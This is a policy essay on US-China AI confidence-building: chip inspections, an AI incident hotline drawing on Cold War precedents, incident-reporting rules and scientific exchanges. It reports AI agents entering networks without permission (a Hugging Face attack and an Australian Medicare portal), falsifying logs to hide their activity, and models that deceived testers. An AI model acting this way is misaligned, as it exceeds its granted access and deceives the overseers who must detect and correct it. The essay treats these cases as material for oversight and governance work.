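Even with limits on cameras, American inspectors counting chips at a Chinese data centre might find Nvidia chips that had reached China in breach of American export restrictions, and Washington would want to know who had supplied them. Beijing therefore has a reason to refuse a visit even if the site is doing nothing dangerous. Inspectors from a third country could count the chips instead and report only the site's total capacity within a broad band. They would need enough expertise to recognise a disguised chip, and both governments' intelligence services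 would be interested in their notes.

### How many visits each side should accept

Copying the Open Skies quotas would work badly for AI. The treaty did not let a member make more flights than it accepted, so two rivals under the same rule could end up with equal numbers of visits to very unequal numbers of sites. If one had ten important data centres and the other a hundred, as in the earlier example, the weaker state would expose a much larger share of its sites.

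The two governments could instead let each side visit one in ten of the other's declared sites every year. If the weaker state had ten sites and the stronger had a hundred, the weaker would accept one visit and make ten. Both would open the same share of their sites, though the stronger state might still object to the imbalance. The rule would also give each government a small reason to declare fewer sites than it has, but satellites are reasonably good at detecting undeclared sites, at least the largest buildings.

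In an even smaller pilot, each government might choose one civilian site that satellites have already photographed and give the other's inspectors a day to count racks and read the meter. The inspectors would then compare the results with the host's declaration. Each host would pick a site with nothing to hide, so the first visit would reveal almost nothing about secret projects, but both sides would learn whether the instruments work and what they disagree about. The members of Open Skies argued over a 500-kilometre limit and a ten-kilometre strip of border. A data-centre agreement will lead to similar disputes, perhaps over a locked room or a rack that the host says belongs to a bank.

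## Setting up a crisis hotline and reporting AI incidents

Declarations and inspections take months to build confidence, but a government that finds a foreign AI agent in its networks may have only hours to decide whether it is under attack. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel for such emergencies. Rival governments have run crisis hotlines since 1963, and the worst failures have occurred when nobody with authority answered rather than when the equipment broke.

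### The line between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev couldn't keep up with events. On 26 October Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter offering a way out. The American embassy in Moscow received it in the morning, Washington time, but the last part didn't reach the State Department until evening, nearly 12 hours later. Before Kennedy could answer, Radio Moscow broadcast a second message with harsher terms. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled handing his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, he announced it on the radio to save time.

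The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened on 30 August 1963. It used teleprinters rather than telephones so that each leader could think before replying and keep an exact record. Each side wrote in its own language, and the other side translated.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow was first seriously used on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and nobody had arranged for the line to reach the White House directly. The duty officer called Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who remembered asking why he was being called about a message for the president. President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages over the following days.

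One of these messages resembles what an AI incident channel would need to carry. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. Johnson sent aircraft towards it, and Soviet commanders could have taken them for American planes joining the war. He told Kosygin over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. But two days later, Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop its advance, and Johnson moved a fleet closer to Syria.

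The hotline mattered less in the war of October 1973. Leonid Brezhnev used it on 23 October to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. When he threatened the next day to act alone, he sent the message through Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Washington raised the alert level of its forces without using the hotline to explain why, leaving Moscow to detect the change itself. Leaders who have a hotline may still choose not to use it, sometimes because they want the other side to worry.

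### Rules for ships and a centre for routine messages

A hotline between leaders doesn't help two captains whose ships are about to collide. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and aimed their guns at each other, and aircraft flew low over ships. In 1967, an American destroyer scraped against Soviet warships on two consecutive days.

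The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 required the American and Soviet navies to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks and to signal what they were about to do. The navies reported incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them in private. By commonly cited American figures, incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year after the agreement. Relations between the two governments were also improving at the time, so the agreement can't account for the whole drop. It also didn't keep the fleets apart in the Mediterranean in October 1973. But the yearly meetings continued after most of the improvement in relations had been lost, probably because officers on both sides wanted to avoid deaths at sea.

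In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in Moscow. The centers began operating around the clock in 1988. Most of their messages are routine notices of missile launches and of weapons moving between bases. Under the New START treaty alone, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices between 2011 and early 2023. Russia then suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate agreement.

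Routine messages give hotline officers practice they would not get if the line were used only for emergencies. Officers who exchange several messages a day know that the equipment works, what a normal message looks like and who is on the other end.

### The calls that China didn't take

The United States and China agreed on a line between their presidents in 1998 and a defence telephone link in 2008. The presidential line was a year old when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. President Clinton tried to reach Jiang Zemin, who didn't take his calls for about a week.

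On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died and the American crew of 24 landed on the island, where China held them for 11 days. Chinese officials did not take the American embassy's calls, and the ambassador did not get a meeting until about 12 hours after the collision. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, and China refused.

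American officials argue that a hotline is most valuable when relations are at their worst. Beijing has explained its silence differently each time. In 2001 it said that the American plane had caused the collision and that Washington owed an apology. In 2023 its defence ministry said that shooting down the balloon had not created the right atmosphere for talks. Chinese analysts often argue more broadly that crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China and so encourage them to continue. The silence also has an institutional cause, because a Chinese official generally can't commit to an account of events before the top leaders have agreed on one. In 2001 those leaders first had to rely on what their own navy told them.

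These explanations call for different remedies. If officials are waiting for instructions, the two governments can agree beforehand on a reply that officials can send without them, such as one that confirms receipt and gives a time for the next message. If Beijing is staying silent to show anger, better procedures won't change much. An AI accident may be easier to discuss than a spy plane, because China gains nothing if a rogue American AI agent keeps operating while officials wait for an apology.

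### How the AI channel came about

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China's foreign ministry called the exchange "in-depth, professional and constructive" (Zhang, *Beijing, Washington take steps to raise awareness on AI*, 2024). Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

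The delegations to the Geneva talks were badly matched. Brookings notes that the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks partly as a way to stabilise the overall relationship, while the Americans treated them as specialised work on risk. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that the Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed.

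Trump and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead their countries' trade negotiations, set up the dialogue and held its first session during their consultations of 20 to 23 September. In those talks, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

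The Washington summit ended on 25 September, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The table draws on Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) and on the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

| | Chinese text | American text |
|---|---|---|
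| Name of the talks | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Next exchange | In November 2026 | By November 2026 |
| Channel | For "AI incidents" | For "SI incidents" |
| Meaning of "incident" | Not defined | Not defined |

Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said both sides had agreed to use his term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and China's text kept "AI". The difference matters only if the two terms are taken to mean different things. In ordinary technical use, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting a clumsy AI agent could say it was not superintelligent.

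The governments also expect different things from the talks. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against letting them drift towards global governance. A Chinese spokesman called the talks an "important pathway" for governing AI worldwide and wanted the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The governments don't need to settle this disagreement to set up a narrow channel for accidents.

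On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue should prevent a misunderstanding "between our two systems". He said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, and that he also expected them to share practices for testing models, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Four days later, AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) said officials would work out the details at the Shenzhen summit.

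They may have done so in private. When Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, Xi called for stronger communication to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. The main AI news Bessent reported from the trip was the understanding on human control of military decisions.

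By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to create the channel but had given no public sign that it was working. Neither is known to have named the people who will answer, published a list of reportable incidents or announced a test. The best indication of what it might cover comes from Bessent, who said the talks could deal with agents that nobody can control and with cyber and biological weapons capabilities reaching non-state groups.

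### Who should answer

A channel led by two trade negotiators has the attention of both presidents, which the Geneva talks lacked, but trade disputes could disrupt it. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A government that is threatening tariffs may not want its chief negotiator to make friendly calls about a software fault.

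Bessent and He could keep political responsibility and leave the daily work to a permanent office on each side. The State Department's risk reduction centre already has staff on duty at all hours. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would need technical staff, who might work in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Each office needs at least one person who can read a network log and one who can reach a minister at any hour. The two sides could fill the same posts at the same rank to avoid repeating the mismatch at Geneva.

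Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two leaders should hear quickly about any AI incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The summit also produced a promise to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, which would give them a separate line. An incident involving an AI agent in a military network could fall under either arrangement, so the two offices would have to forward messages to each other without arguing over which is responsible.

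### Which incidents should count

Experts have suggested several thresholds. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

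Chan's threshold would result in few hotline calls, but it depends on the damage, which nobody may know for days. Triolo's threshold depends on what the agent did, which its operator can establish sooner, but it would also cover many trivial events, such as an agent guessing a password on an abandoned website.

The two governments could divide the messages by urgency. A government would send an urgent notice when an agent enters a government, military, medical, financial or infrastructure network in the other country, or when the agent's operator can't stop it. It would also send one if a frontier model's weights were stolen and the thief might use the model against the other side. It would report lesser intrusions in a weekly list. The list would give the staff routine practice like that of the nuclear centres, and it would show each side how often the other's agents intrude by accident,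 so that another case would look less like an attack.

The rules must also say which country gives notice, because a model may come from one country, run in a second and cause trouble in a third. In October 2026, security researchers reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent that were seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division said the activity came from its evaluations of other developers' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting, according to AFP. The simplest rule is that the country where the operator is located should give notice, because its government can order the operator to stop.

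### How fast, and how much to say

A government that waits until it understands an accident will give notice too late. It would do better to send a short alert within 24 hours of the developer recognising the problem, and a fuller account within three days. The table shows an alert about an invented incident.

| Field | Entry | What the sender leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | An agent run by an American company entered a hospital network in Chengdu without permission | The name of the model, if the company hasn't released it |
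| When | 3 March, 02:10 to 05:40, universal time | Nothing |
| Present state | The company has shut the agent down | How the company monitors its agents |
| How to recognise it | Four internet addresses that the agent used | The rest of the company's network |
| What the hospital should do | Disconnect one server and install a named update | Instructions for exploiting the flaw |
| Cause | The company believes it was an accident; the government hasn't confirmed this | Intelligence sources |
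| Next message | By 6 March | Nothing |

The most important entries are the times and the internet addresses, because the hospital can compare them with its own records. The line on cause is deliberately uncertain, because if an official says on the first day that there was no danger and has to correct that on the third, the rival will have less reason to believe the next alert.

Keeping the flaw secret is the hardest part, because a skilled reader can often work it out from the update that repairs it. Chinese intelligence might then use the flaw elsewhere before others had installed the update. The sender has to weigh this risk against the harm to the hospital. If disconnecting one server keeps patients safe in the meantime, the sender could delay the technical details by a few days.

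### Proving that a message is genuine

An AI incident channel faces two threats that the designers of the 1963 Washington-Moscow hotline didn't have to consider. A program may be able to imitate an official's voice, and the AI agent that caused the emergency may have entered the networks that carry the messages. Written messages sent over separate equipment with no internet connection would therefore be safer than a telephone call.

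The Moscow line used one-time tapes, long strings of random characters that each country prepared and delivered through its embassy. The sender combined each character of the message with one from the tape, and the receiver used an identical tape to reverse the step. Each side then destroyed the part of the tape it had used. A forger without the tape could produce only gibberish, and neither country had to show the other its secret ciphers. Washington and Beijing could also exchange keys by hand, or use modern digital signatures on devices that both had inspected.

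American and Soviet operators tested their line every hour, taking turns to send passages from literature and other harmless texts. Frequent tests matter because a fault can stay hidden until someone tries to use the line. If a line breaks at a random moment, the fault goes unnoticed for half an hour on average with hourly tests, and for about 15 days with monthly ones. A daily exchange of test messages between Washington and Beijing would cost almost nothing, and a missed reply would show that something was wrong. Every few months the two offices could also rehearse an invented accident with the companies, since testing the equipment can't show whether a developer's staff know whom to call.

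### What has to exist at home

A government can't tell another about AI incidents that its own companies haven't reported. Triolo said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

The American rules have large gaps. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state emergency office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and covers a model deceiving its developer only if the deception shows a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. An agent that quietly reads foreign medical records may fit neither description. New York's RAISE Act will require reports to state officials within 72 hours. An incident channel would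 need reports to reach Washington, and to arrive sooner than these laws require.

Chinese cybersecurity rules in force since November 2025 are faster, giving operators of critical infrastructure as little as an hour to report a major incident. But they deal mainly with harm to the operator's own network. The Chinese government would probably learn that a Chinese hospital was a victim much sooner than it would learn that a Chinese company's agent had entered someone else's network. Chan told AFP that Chinese laboratories fear revealing things that might hurt their reputation, which is already a handicap abroad.

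Companies everywhere fear being penalized for reporting incidents. A rule could make reporting easier by promising that the government won't fine a company solely on the basis of a timely, honest report. The reporting deadline should run from when an employee first has good reason to suspect an incident, because a developer that has to be certain before it reports can delay for weeks while it investigates.

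### Contact points for cyber incidents

Governments have tried something similar for ordinary hacking. In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to send notices about dangerous cyber activity through their nuclear risk reduction centres, and opened a direct line between senior security officials. On 31 October 2016, American officials used the centres to warn Moscow not to interfere with the coming presidential election. Russia acknowledged the message, but Russian intelligence had already stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails. American officials saw no Russian attempt to change votes on election day, but they can't tell whether the warning prevented one.

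The message got through, but a government that had decided on an operation could still acknowledge the message and deny everything. The 2013 arrangement was meant largely for a different problem, intrusions that look hostile but aren't. Rogue AI agents may make such intrusions much more common.

Members of the OSCE have named national contact points for cyber incidents since 2013, and the United Nations opened a worldwide directory in May 2024. States can list both a diplomat and a technical expert. The organisers send test messages to check whether anyone replies, because officials change jobs and telephone numbers go out of date. The directory reaches far more countries than a bilateral hotline, but its contacts have no obligation to give a useful answer, so it helps most between governments that already want to talk.

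### An agreement for military robots

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, American specialists in military technology, proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on the Incidents at Sea agreement. Autonomous ships and aircraft will meet in disputed waters and airspace, and their programs may react to each other in ways that neither side's engineers foresaw.

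The naval agreement relied on captains who could signal, hear a reply and use their judgement. A drone has no captain on board, so states would have to write the rules into its software and tell other states enough about how it behaves that they can avoid provoking it. For example, a navy might announce that its drones will turn away from any vessel that comes within a certain distance. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking autonomous vehicles so that foreign crews would know they were dealing with a machine.

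The best argument for such rules is that each side benefits from following them even if it distrusts the other, just as drivers benefit from keeping to one side of the road. However, predictable drones are easier to trick or block, so a navy will want to keep their wartime behaviour secret. The proposal also fits robots that meet at sea or in the air much better than software agents, because a rogue agent in a hospital network doesn't meet a Chinese counterpart and has no agreed way to signal. For software agents, the useful part of the naval model is the yearly private meeting, where specialists could review the past year's incidents without the press.

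### Two incidents from 2026 as tests

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. The company disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Both companies are American, so no foreign government had to interpret the attack, but China's government might have had to if the target had been a Chinese company.

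The channel would need to carry questions as well as warnings. One that carried only warnings from the source country would have gone unused for a week after the attack ended, because nobody in Washington knew whose agents were responsible. The Chinese victim would have known about the attack by 16 July at the latest. Beijing could have sent the attackers' internet addresses to Washington that day, and Washington could have asked every large American developer to search its records. OpenAI might then have identified the agents before 20 July.

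The agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, VOA reported, citing Reuters. Any record the agents could access is therefore poor evidence of what they did. A follow-up message should identify the sources of its evidence and include records held by someone else, such as the network provider.

An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, and the Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. Australia is a close American ally with many ways to reach Washington, so a lack of communication channels can't explain the delay. The delay includes both the time OpenAI took to notice the breach and the time it took to report it. If the company had recognised the breach on the first day, the 24-hour rule proposed above would have cut the wait from 84 days to one. If it had noticed only in September, the rule would have saved little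 time, and better monitoring of the agents would have mattered more.

If the portal had been Chinese, investigators in Beijing might have found the intrusion themselves during those 84 days. They would have seen an American program reading citizens' health records, with no message from Washington about it. Christopher LaRoche pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

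A hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia. AI agents built by American developers can cause trouble in any country with an internet connection, so the duty to notify should cover every affected government, perhaps through the contacts in the United Nations directory.

### When nobody answers, or the answer is a lie

Judging by past experience, Beijing will quite likely leave some American messages unanswered, and Washington may do the same if the question is awkward. An unanswered alert still has some value because the hospital can use the addresses and advice in it. An unanswered question is worse because the side that asked may have been counting on a reply. Neither government should therefore postpone defensive steps, such as disconnecting a server, while it waits, but it could hold back retaliation for a fixed period, such as 48 hours, if the damage isn't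 spreading.

The channel will leak some intelligence. If Beijing asks about an intrusion, Washington learns that China has detected it, and roughly how. If the intruder belonged to an American intelligence agency, Washington would have to lie, which would ruin the channel if Beijing found out, or refuse to answer, which would be almost a confession. The two governments could avoid this by limiting their answers to what civilian developers have reported. "No company has reported such an incident to us" can be true whoever was responsible, but it is less reassuring because both sides would know that it leaves out intelligence agencies.

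A government could use the hotline as cover for an attack by releasing an AI agent on purpose, waiting until the victim noticed, and then apologising for an accident. The more easily an attacker could send a message, the less that message should reassure the victim. To illustrate this with invented figures, suppose that of 100 serious intrusions by AI agents, 70 are accidents and 30 are attacks. The table compares two messages. The first is a prompt notice with evidence that the victim can check, which would follow 80% of accidents but only 20% of attacks. The second is a bare denial after the victim complains, which would follow 90% of accidents and 80% of attacks.

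| | Prompt notice with evidence | Denial after a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that produce it | 56 | 63 |
| Attacks that produce it | 6 | 24 |
| Chance of an attack if the message comes | 10% | 28% |
| Chance of an attack if it doesn't come | 63% | 46% |

The denial barely changes the original estimate of 30%, but the notice changes it a great deal, because an attacker who sends one early reveals the addresses, helps the victim fix the vulnerability and loses most of what the attack was meant to gain. An attacker may still send a notice to deceive, as happens with 6 of the 62 notices in the example. A government that has had several "accidental" intrusions into power stations in one year should no longer start from 30%.

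The bottom row shows a risk for honest governments. Once both sides expect prompt notices, a missing one makes an accident look like an attack. If Washington had promised Beijing a notice within 24 hours and a developer then took 84 days to report a breach, the promise would have made Beijing more suspicious. The two governments should therefore promise only what their domestic reporting can deliver. If they can't yet guarantee fast warnings, they should start the channel with questions and routine lists.

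## Exchanging scientists and doing joint technical work

Engineers can judge a warning about an AI accident more easily if they already know the engineers who wrote it. Rival states have brought their technical experts together in three ways. Unofficial experts can meet, which diplomats call Track II, or Track 1.5 if officials join in a private capacity. Laboratories can send staff to one another's sites. The two sides can also run a joint experiment, measuring the same thing and comparing results. Meetings take little effort, but it is hard to prove that they changed anything. A joint experiment takes months of work and needs government permission, but it leaves both sides with the same data.

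### Pugwash and the test ban

The best-known Track II meetings are the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. They began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. According to Rani's case study *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, which draws heavily on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, American and Soviet scientists had almost no chance to discuss nuclear policy with each other before that meeting.

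Pugwash's part in the 1963 test ban is disputed. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations that would detect underground explosions and reduce the need for foreign inspectors. Three months later, Khrushchev offered to accept three such stations, along with two or three inspections a year. The United States wanted at least seven inspections, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, so it didn't need the stations.

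The scientists' idea reached the Soviet leader quickly but never became part of the treaty. The historian Paul Rubinson still found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash had a key role in the ban, according to an EA Forum summary of his *Pugwash literature review* (2019). Rubinson also explains that Pugwash is hard to research because its conferences were private and its organisation was complex. The physicist von Hippel, in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (2025), gives more weight to public opinion. He thinks politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged, and he begins his account of the test ban with the huge American explosion at Bikini Atoll in 1954.

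### Pugwash and missile defence

Researchers have examined Pugwash's influence on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty more closely. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing missiles to shoot down incoming warheads. American scientists came to believe that these defences would make everyone less safe. The cheapest response to a rival's defences would be to build more warheads. In a crisis, a defended country would also have more reason to strike first, because its defences would then have to stop only a weakened retaliation.

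The Americans took this argument to Pugwash. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical. Later that year, after informal meetings outside the main conferences, he was more sympathetic, according to two Americans who met him before and after. Members of the Soviet group had connections to the top leadership, and the Soviet government watched their discussions. Political leaders noticed when a leading Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defence at a conference in 1967.

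It is much less certain that the scientists changed the leaders' minds. In June 1967 Premier Kosygin was still justifying missile defences to President Johnson. Rani found very little evidence of scientists appealing directly to Soviet leaders, who could also have heard the argument from American officials. The leaders may simply have concluded that the defences wouldn't work, in which case they gave up little by signing the treaty. Rani considers this about as likely as Evangelista's view that the leaders still had some faith in the technology and that the scientists' warnings were crucial.

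A draft Soviet memorandum from September 1972 gives Pugwash more credit, saying its proposals contributed to six agreements, including the test ban and the ABM Treaty. The memorandum comes from the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov and is quoted in slides on the website of the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. Millionshchikov helped lead the Soviet group and was reporting on its achievements to the Academy of Sciences, so he had reason to claim a lot.

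Rani chose Pugwash to find out how much Track II can achieve at its best, so the case is weak evidence about ordinary dialogues. It also doesn't support the common claim that such meetings generate new ideas, since the Americans had worked out their argument at home. They needed the meetings so they could repeat it, over months, to people who had come to believe they were sincere.

### Seismic stations near Semipalatinsk

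In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install seismic stations around the Soviet nuclear test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Berger, Brune and colleagues report in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that researchers from three American universities set up the first of three stations on 9 July. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that this was the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site, and that Thomas Cochran of the NRDC said his group had received strong Soviet support.

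The stations recorded earthquakes and chemical explosions, but not Soviet nuclear tests. Gorbachev's testing moratorium was in force at first, and when testing resumed in 1987, the Soviet side had the instruments switched off during nuclear tests. According to a grant summary on Grantome, the recordings showed how seismic waves travel through the region, which outsiders previously had to study from Iran, Afghanistan and India, across geologically active ground.

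The rock mattered because the Reagan administration was accusing the Soviet Union of probably breaking a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Analysts estimate an explosion's yield Y, in kilotons, from its seismic magnitude m. Seismologists have used these formulas for the two countries' main sites:

- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y
- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

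Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the seismic signal than the rock under Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, so the same bomb looks larger at Semipalatinsk. A legal 150-kiloton test there has a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who put that figure into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons and conclude that Moscow had broken the treaty. American officials corrected for the difference, but many seismologists thought the correction was too small.

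Amramina and Pilipenko write in a Russian history of the project that it helped unblock negotiations and show that the accusations were mistaken. American officials were less impressed at the time and had their own plans for measuring explosions. The project's clearest effect was to show that Soviet authorities would allow American instruments into one of their most secret regions, which many in Washington had doubted.

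### The governments' own experiment

The two governments then held the Joint Verification Experiment. To measure a bomb's yield, American officials preferred to lower a cable into a hole near it, while Soviet officials preferred seismic instruments. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. On 17 August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September, Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk.

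In June 1990 the two presidents signed new verification rules that allowed both methods, and the 1974 treaty took effect that December. This is the best evidence that joint technical work affected a government decision, because the governments designed the experiment to settle a question that was delaying their treaty. The influence of the NRDC's scientists on the governments is harder to judge.

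### American help for Russian laboratories

Some of the weapons scientists who met during the 1988 experiment stayed in touch. In February 1992, Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, visited the two main Russian weapons laboratories, in cities that had been closed to foreigners. The laboratories began with joint experiments on very strong magnetic fields, a basic physics subject that interested both sides.

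In 1994 American and Russian staff moved on to the more urgent problem of securing Russia's plutonium and enriched uranium, which had been protected by guards, closed cities and fear of the police. Those protections were weakening. In 1992 an engineer at a plant in Podolsk had stolen about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time, without his employer noticing. The staff installed radiation detectors at gates and introduced better ways of weighing and recording the material. The work spread to dozens of sites and continued until Russia ended most of it in late 2014, after it seized Crimea.

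Hecker credits much of the progress to personal trust between the scientists. Money probably mattered as much, since the United States paid for most of the equipment when Russia could not. Both governments also feared that someone would steal nuclear material. The exchange improved security at particular buildings for twenty years, but it didn't prevent the wider relationship from collapsing.

### The exchange with China and the Cox Report

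The American laboratories began a similar programme with Chinese weapons scientists in the mid-1990s, working on arms-control verification and the protection of nuclear material. In July 1998 the two sides jointly demonstrated equipment for protecting such material at a nuclear institute near Beijing, but the programme ended within a year.

In a report published in May 1999, a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing design information on American nuclear warheads and warned that scientific exchanges gave Chinese visitors opportunities to collect secrets. A group of scholars at Stanford University responded that the report contained errors and unsupported claims. In an intelligence assessment, American analysts concluded that espionage had probably sped up Chinese weapons work, but they couldn't determine how much China had gained from spying and how much from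 open publications and its own research.

The most serious alleged theft, of information about the W-88 warhead, dated from before the laboratory programme, but the programme had few defenders once it was publicly linked to spying. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-American scientist at Los Alamos, spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before prosecutors dropped 58 of 59 charges and the judge apologised to him. He pleaded guilty to the remaining charge, mishandling classified information, and nobody proved that he had spied for China. American and Chinese specialists didn't open a joint nuclear security centre in Beijing until 2016.

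An AI exchange could end the same way even if nobody leaked anything through it. Its organisers should keep a record of who attended, which files they brought and what they discussed, so that officials can use it to check any later accusation.

### A form that nobody missed

To encourage scientific contact, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to declare planned conferences, exchanges and other contacts between biologists each year. They dropped this declaration in 2011. By then anyone could find conferences online, and scientists didn't need a government list to meet one another. The list also couldn't show whether researchers from a secret programme were attending, or what they said. Two governments that wanted to declare their AI exchanges would learn more from a short account of what the scientists had tested than from a count of meetings.

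### AI scientists in conference

The closest AI counterpart to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists four meetings.

| Meeting | What the scientists asked for |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated government action, and a third of AI research spending for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power, deceives its makers or helps build weapons |
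| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Stronger guarantees of human control, after tests in which models behaved deceptively |

Prominent Chinese scientists have taken part from the start. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a Turing Award winner, as a signatory of the first three statements. The Canadian laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have also signed. Under the Venice proposal, developers would have to show their own governments that their systems won't cross the Beijing red lines, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

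These meetings probably change fewer minds than Pugwash did, because many of the participants were already worried about advanced AI. But a joint statement makes it harder for politicians in either country to dismiss such worries as foreign propaganda. Chinese and Western experts have also kept meeting elsewhere. Concordia AI held a forum in Shanghai in July 2026 with Bengio and the Chinese researchers Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan, according to its *AI Safety in China*. One of Concordia AI's staff also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

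Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports that Concordia counts 12 Track II (unofficial) dialogue series on AI safety between China and the West. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run one on AI and national security since 2019. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology, took part in several dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. According to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), she said people could be more candid there because they didn't have to reach a public consensus. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, said that for the first time he was hearing Chinese participants admit they were behind in some areas but argue that AI was too important not to discuss.

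The discussions have had less visible effect on Chinese companies. Only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year, according to Concordia figures cited in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). When Chinese companies renewed their safety commitments in July 2025, DeepSeek was not among them (AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*).

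### Joint testing without China

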